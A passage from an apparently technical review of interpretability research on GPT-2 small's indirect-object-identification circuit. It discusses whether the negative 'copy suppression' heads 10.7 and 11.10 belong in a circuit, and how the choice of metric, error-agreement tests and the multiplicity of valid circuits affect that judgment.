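There may also be no single correct list of components. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC repeatedly on Pythia models that had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence. They varied how common the tokens were in the training data and obtained 75 circuits. The circuits contained different connections, even across repeated searches with equally common tokens. But connections found with one group of tokens generally worked for the others too, and the researchers found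 no reliable evidence that the circuits performed different computations.

They did not study the IOI task, but its negative heads could produce the same ambiguity. Wang and colleagues' circuit scores about the same whether it keeps only head 10.7 or only head 11.10, so a search could return either version.

Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. This would remove connections kept by chance, but it could also remove real suppressors. If half the runs kept head 10.7 and the other half head 11.10, neither head's connections would appear in most runs, and the final circuit would contain no negative heads.

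## Should a circuit include components that work against the task, and what should measure them?

Whether heads 10.7 and 11.10 belong in a circuit depends on what researchers want the circuit to explain and how they measure a head's effect. The logit difference, the usual score on the IOI task, misses part of what these heads do.

### What the logit difference misses

The logit difference compares two names, so it stays the same when a head lowers both names' logits by the same amount. For example, if a model chooses between the two names and "the", a head that subtracts 1 from each name's logit makes "the" more likely without changing the logit difference.

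| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Logits of IO, S and "the" | 3, 0, 2 | 2, −1, 2 |
| Logit difference | 3 | 3 |
| Probability of IO | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Probability of "the" | 0.26 | 0.49 |

The head leaves the logit difference unchanged but lowers the correct name's probability by almost a third, so that it ties with "the". If the head subtracted slightly more, the model would output "the" instead. The KL divergence between the two sets of predictions is about 0.11 nats, so it does reflect the change.

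Head 10.7 can have this kind of effect because it lowers the logit of any name it attends to. If it lowered Mary's logit by 2 and John's by 1.5, the logit difference would fall by only 0.5.

KL divergence also has a limitation, which is that it gives little weight to unlikely tokens. Suppose a head raises the probability of the correct word from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the probabilities of the other words shrink in proportion. The loss falls by 0.69, but the KL divergence between the two distributions is only about 0.0003.

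### Three scores for head 10.7

McDougall and colleagues ablated everything head 10.7 does except copy suppression. This preserved 76.9% of the head's effect as measured by KL divergence, 82% by net change in loss and 45% by absolute change in loss.

The two loss scores differ in how they treat completions where the head does harm. Let L be the normal loss on a completion, L_CS the loss when only copy suppression remains, and L_MA the loss when researchers mean-ablate the head's whole direct effect. Then

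net effect explained = 1 − mean(L_CS − L) / mean(L_MA − L)

absolute effect explained = 1 − mean|L_CS − L| / mean|L_MA − L|

An invented example with two completions gives figures close to the real ones. The head helps on one completion and harms the other.

| Change in loss | Head helps | Head harms | Mean | Mean absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole direct effect removed | +0.50 | −0.40 | +0.05 | 0.45 |
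| Only copy suppression kept | +0.26 | −0.24 | +0.01 | 0.25 |
| Effect explained | | | 80% | 44% |

The reduced head loses about half of the help and more than half of the harm. These losses nearly cancel in the net score, which therefore looks good, but the absolute score counts both.

Head 10.7 harms almost as many completions as it helps, so cancellation matters when scoring it. McDougall and colleagues think the absolute score is low because the head isn't very useful in many completions. In the 1% of completions where the loss changes most, the ablation preserves 73.3% of the absolute effect.

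The KL divergence score falls between the two loss scores, partly because the ablation keeps the head's effect only on tokens that the model already considers likely. It therefore discards any effect on a correct word with a very low probability, which makes the absolute loss score much worse but barely changes the KL divergence score. In the researchers' data, large changes in loss with little KL divergence were more common than the reverse.

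Each measure suits a different question. Net loss is closest to what training optimizes, so it is relevant to why the head is useful. KL divergence shows how much the head changes the model's predictions overall. Absolute loss is the strictest test of whether copy suppression explains the head's effect on the correct word in each case, and by this measure copy suppression explains less than half of the effect.

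McDougall and colleagues found that most heads in the last three layers, not just the negative ones, make the prediction worse on more than a quarter of completions. Whether a component works against the task therefore depends on which prompts researchers average over, and head 10.7 usually does harm on IOI sentences.

### Scoring circuits on the model's mistakes

Circuit studies mostly focus on prompts the model gets right. Mueller and colleagues exclude every example the model gets wrong from the part of their benchmark about finding concepts inside models. But if suppressors sometimes cause errors, a circuit without suppressors should differ most from the model on the excluded examples.

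Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, measure how often a circuit gives the same answer as the model, separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. They take the model's answer to be the candidate with the highest logit, and on the IOI task the candidates are the two names. A circuit gets no credit for answering correctly where the model made a mistake.

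GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. The researchers tested each circuit on those 884 prompts and on 10,000 that the model got right. The table shows the results when they replaced everything outside the circuit with averages over ABC prompts. Faithfulness is the circuit's logit difference on the usual scale, where 1 means it equals the model's.

| Circuit | Faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when it is wrong |
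|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning (a learned mask) | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The 26-head circuit nearly matches the model's average score but reproduces fewer than one in six of its errors. It contains both negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, so including them isn't enough to explain the model's errors. The other three methods all searched for circuits by KL divergence from the model's predictions, and their circuits also miss most errors. One likely reason is that the model made errors on only about 1% of the prompts used in the search.

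Zhang and colleagues checked whether the model's errors are just cases where its margin between the two names is small, so that a slight disturbance could reverse the answer. They paired each error with a correct answer that had a similar margin. The 26-head circuit still agreed with the model on 94.9% of the correct answers and only 14.8% of the errors.

Raising the weight on errors to half of ACDC's search objective increased its agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37.0% but reduced its agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%. The choice of ablation also matters. When the ablation used outputs from individual ABC prompts instead of averages, the 26-head circuit reproduced 40.6% of errors but agreed with only 91.2% of correct answers.

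The gap also appears outside IOI. On grade-school science questions, a circuit with 1% of Gemma-2 2B's connections matched 80.3% of the model's correct answers and 54.4% of its wrong ones, even though 38.4% of the examples used to find the circuit were errors. But on a task about completing Python documentation, one circuit reproduced errors slightly more often than correct answers.

Error agreement on IOI has the same weakness as the logit difference, because both compare only the two names. Neither changes if a head lowers both names' logits equally and the model outputs "the". Zhang and colleagues regard matching errors as a necessary but not sufficient test of an explanation.

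### Do the negative heads cause errors?

Zhang and colleagues searched for heads missing from the 26-head circuit. They rewarded additions that reproduced the model's errors and penalized those that made the circuit larger or noticeably worse on correct answers. The final version added 63 combinations of a head and a token position. On 26,000 new prompts, this raised agreement with the model on its errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers from 99.3% to 98.9%.

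Random additions of a similar structure reached at most 41.3%. Shifting the circuit's output towards the subject's name, with the same loss of correct answers, reached 20.4%. So the non-random additions seem to capture something about particular prompts, not just a general tendency to make more mistakes.

The researchers then traced the 137 errors that the larger circuit had gained. In one example, the model completes "Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" with "Courtney" instead of "Sara". Information about the object, here the bone, changes the output of the S-inhibition heads, so the name movers attend more to the repeated name and copy it. Passing only the changed S-inhibition signal to the name movers in the original circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 errors.

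Copy suppression predicts that head 10.7 opposes errors of this kind. If the name movers predict "Courtney", the head should attend to "Courtney" and lower its logit, which would favour the correct answer. The experiment can't confirm this, because the researchers passed the signal to the positive, negative and backup name movers together.

The negative heads do contribute to errors by another route. Five heads in the first layer change how the model represents the correct name, which changes the keys that later heads use to find it. In an example where the correct answer is "Katie" and the model answers "Vanessa", a positive name mover attends less to "Katie" and a negative one attends more. Both changes favour "Vanessa". Restoring the changed keys reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, but that figure covers the whole route, so the negative heads' share is unknown.

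This route also fits McDougall and colleagues' finding that head 10.7's attention depends on the basic identity of each earlier name as well as on the prediction. A change to the name's representation could therefore increase the head's attention even when the name movers predict that name less strongly.

Another study of GPT-2 small's failures doesn't implicate the negative heads. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran the model on 300 IOI prompts and used a sparse autoencoder to compare its activations on successes and failures. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. The direction most strongly associated with failure was labelled as relating to cryptographic keys. Deleting it didn't improve accuracy on those 45 prompts, which went from 6.7% to 4.4%.

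Moghadasi and Ghaderi read the activations at the input to layer 8, before either negative head has acted, and didn't ablate any heads. Their results therefore don't show whether 10.7 and 11.10 are responsible. Like the bone example, the results do show that the object can affect the answer, although the standard account of the task treats objects as interchangeable.

The audit also defines failure more broadly. It counts every prompt where the first word the model generates is not the correct name, whereas Zhang and colleagues count only those where the model ranks the wrong name above the correct one. This may be one reason the model fails on 20% of the audit's prompts but on less than 1% of theirs. Under the broader definition, a suppressor could cause a failure by pushing the correct name below a word such as "the". Ablating 10.7 and 11.10 on the "keys" prompts would test this directly.

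### Statistical tests of a circuit

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* offers three strict tests.

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to score above the model as below it.
- Independence: once researchers remove the circuit, the score of what remains should have no relationship to the full model's score across prompts.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a connection from a path added at random.

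The 2022 IOI circuit fails all three tests. Two circuits that researchers had built into small models passed all three, but none of the four circuits found in trained models passed the equivalence test. The IOI circuit does much better when compared with random circuits, and is significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections.

The equivalence test would penalize leaving out the suppressors if this made the circuit score higher than the model on most prompts. But it counts only how often the circuit scores higher, not by how much. It would fail a circuit that scores 0.01 above the model on every prompt and pass one that scores 3 too high on half the prompts and 3 too low on the rest. The test also uses the logit difference between the two names, so it can't detect equal suppression of both.

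The paper found that about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections could be removed with little effect on faithfulness. As the researchers removed more connections, starting with the least important, faithfulness sometimes improved and sometimes got worse. The paper mentions negative heads as an example of the complexity behind this but doesn't isolate them, so this is a plausible explanation rather than a finding.

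### Four positions on including them

One option is to leave the suppressors out. Mueller and colleagues consider this legitimate if the aim is to find the components that improve performance, and they say earlier studies led by Meng, Stolfo and Nikankin took this approach. The best argument for it is that head 10.7 doesn't help the model choose Mary over John. A reader who wants to know how the model finds the right name needs the heads that detect the repetition and copy the remaining name, and including a head that then lowers that name's score distracts from the explanation.

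Leaving suppressors out of a circuit works as long as nobody treats the resulting circuit as a description of the whole model. McDougall and colleagues warn that methods that find only the helpful components will not explain a model's behaviour faithfully. Nobody seems to argue that a circuit should never contain suppressors.

Wang and colleagues took the opposite approach and included both negative heads in their circuit. Mueller and colleagues consider this the right choice if the aim is to explain the full algorithm. They argue that an account mentioning only the name movers gets the model's confidence wrong.

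One objection to including every component with an effect is that there is no natural stopping point, since most late heads help on some prompts and hurt on others. Researchers have to choose a threshold, but they must do the same for helpful components. A more serious problem is that the description is still incomplete with the known suppressors included, since the 26-head circuit reproduces only 15.2% of the model's errors.

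One could also treat the negative heads as general machinery that the task merely triggers. Because head 10.7 also acts against repeated sequences of random tokens, McDougall and colleagues conclude that a component can appear to use a task-specific algorithm while carrying out a more general one. If head 10.7 is general machinery, "negative name mover" is a misleading name, and the head belongs in a separate list of mechanisms that operate on all text, much as Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running without counting them as part of the circuit.

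No source, including McDougall and colleagues, proposes removing the heads from the circuit because they are general. That rule would also remove induction heads and previous token heads. The IOI circuit needs both, though they also work on ordinary text. Researchers can test how specific a set of heads is by patching it on other tasks, but a general mechanism can still affect the answer on IOI. The generality of 10.7 justifies describing it as a copy suppression head, but not leaving it out of the circuit.

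The last option is to publish both versions of a circuit, with and without the suppressors, and report each component's signed effect. No source proposes exactly this, but Mueller and colleagues come closest by scoring methods separately on CPR and CMD. Reporting both versions would keep readers from mistaking a circuit that performs well for one that behaves like the model. It would take little extra work because researchers have usually measured the signed effects already.

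However, the sign of a head's effect can change under different conditions. Head 10.7 has a negative effect on normal IOI prompts, but Wang and colleagues found a positive one after they ablated the name movers. A signed effect is therefore useful only when reported with the prompts, score and ablation that produced it.

### How the positions fare in practice

To explain why the model answered "Vanessa" instead of "Katie", a researcher needs to know that a name mover attended less to "Katie" and that a negative head attended more to it. A circuit with only helpful components shows only the first. Knowing that 10.7 suppresses copies in general is also useful, since it suggests that the head would oppose the error in the bone example. An average signed effect would hide the difference between the head's effects on right and wrong answers, because the model answers more than 99% of the prompts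 correctly. Researchers would have to report signs separately for right and wrong answers, as Zhang and colleagues do for agreement.

Researchers need to include the suppressors in the circuit to predict the effects of ablations. With a helper-only account, they would not predict that removing 10.7 raises the logit difference. They would also overestimate the damage from removing the name movers, because the negative heads supply part of the compensation. Including the negative heads fixes both problems on IOI, but researchers need the general account of these heads to predict what happens on other text, where removing 10.7 makes the model's predictions worse on average.

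The signed list is useful even for raising accuracy, the goal for which leaving out suppressors seems most attractive. A circuit without suppressors can give the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the model does. But someone who wants to improve the model by switching off a few heads needs to know which heads to switch off, and the signed list includes them while a list of helpers doesn't.

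How much removing the negative heads could help also depends on the measure. GPT-2 small already prefers the correct name on more than 99% of the prompts used by Zhang and colleagues, so removing the heads could fix less than 1% of answers by that measure. It could help more if the model has to generate the name, because the correct name could then rise above words such as "the". The general account makes clear that any gain would have to be weighed against worse predictions on ordinary text.

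A circuit meant to explain errors and predict the effects of ablations should include the suppressors. Signed effects add the information needed to improve accuracy, and a general account of what the components do shows where else intervening on them would matter. A circuit with only the helpful components is still useful for showing which components are enough to get the right answer.

### When many circuits fit

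Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, challenge an assumption behind the debate so far, that there is one circuit to include the heads in. They searched GPT-2 small for circuits that could perform the IOI task with every other connection set to zero, and penalized each new circuit for reusing connections from earlier ones.

They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that both preferred the correct name on every prompt. Only 96 connections, 4.1% of those in either circuit, appeared in both. When they repeated the search to get 20 circuits, with an average accuracy of 99.6%, only 11 connections appeared in all 20.

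The researchers extracted a circuit of only three of those 11 connections, and it still chose the correct name 86.7% of the time. The connections run from the input to the first MLP, from there to head 10.7, and from 10.7 to the output. Head 10.7 is the best-known head that works against the task, yet this circuit usually gets the task right with no other attention head.

In this circuit, 10.7 may help with the task by lowering John's logit more than Mary's. The circuit keeps only the input that determines what the head writes. The inputs that determine where it attends are zero, so it should attend equally to every token. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which has 14 tokens, "John" would get 2/14 of the attention and "Mary" 1/14. Since the head lowers the logits of the tokens it attends to, it would lower John's about twice as much as Mary's. Tigges and colleagues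 gave a similar explanation for suppression heads that help with the task in Pythia.

In the intact model, head 10.7 attends mainly to "Mary" and works against the task. The three-connection circuit therefore shows something the model's components can do, but not how the model normally produces its answer. The sign of a head's effect should be measured in the intact model, because the same weights can help or hurt depending on the rest of the network.

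The researchers also report that the full model's accuracy stays above 99% if they remove any one of the three connections, but falls to about 31% if they remove any two. One such pair is 10.7's input from the first MLP and its direct connection to the output. This drop is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that removing 10.7's direct effect raises the logit difference. The drop needs to be replicated before anyone treats it as evidence that the model depends on this head.

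Chen and colleagues conclude that a discovered circuit is only one of many valid ways to carry out the task. If an accurate circuit leaves out the suppressor head 10.7, the head isn't necessary for the task, but it may still affect the model's answers. If the circuit includes 10.7, the head may play a different role there than it does in the full model. To learn what the head does in the model, researchers have to measure its effect with the rest of the model running.

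The circuits differ partly because the search uses a standard that many different circuits can meet. A circuit only has to rank one name above the other, and the unmodified model also scores 100% on the prompts used to test the three connections, so those prompts contain no errors for a circuit to reproduce.

A stricter objective makes the circuits found by a search more alike. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning several times on IOI with two objectives. When the objective was only to predict the correct name, the least similar pair of circuits shared 6.4% of their combined connections. When it was to match the model's predictions for every token, the least similar pair shared 34%. Chen and colleagues attribute this stability to the objective and don't take it as a sign of a single underlying mechanism. Matching every token also makes it harder to ignore suppressors, since head 10.7 changes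 the probabilities of words other than the two names. But two circuits found this way could still differ in most of their connections, so the search alone couldn't settle which suppressors belong.
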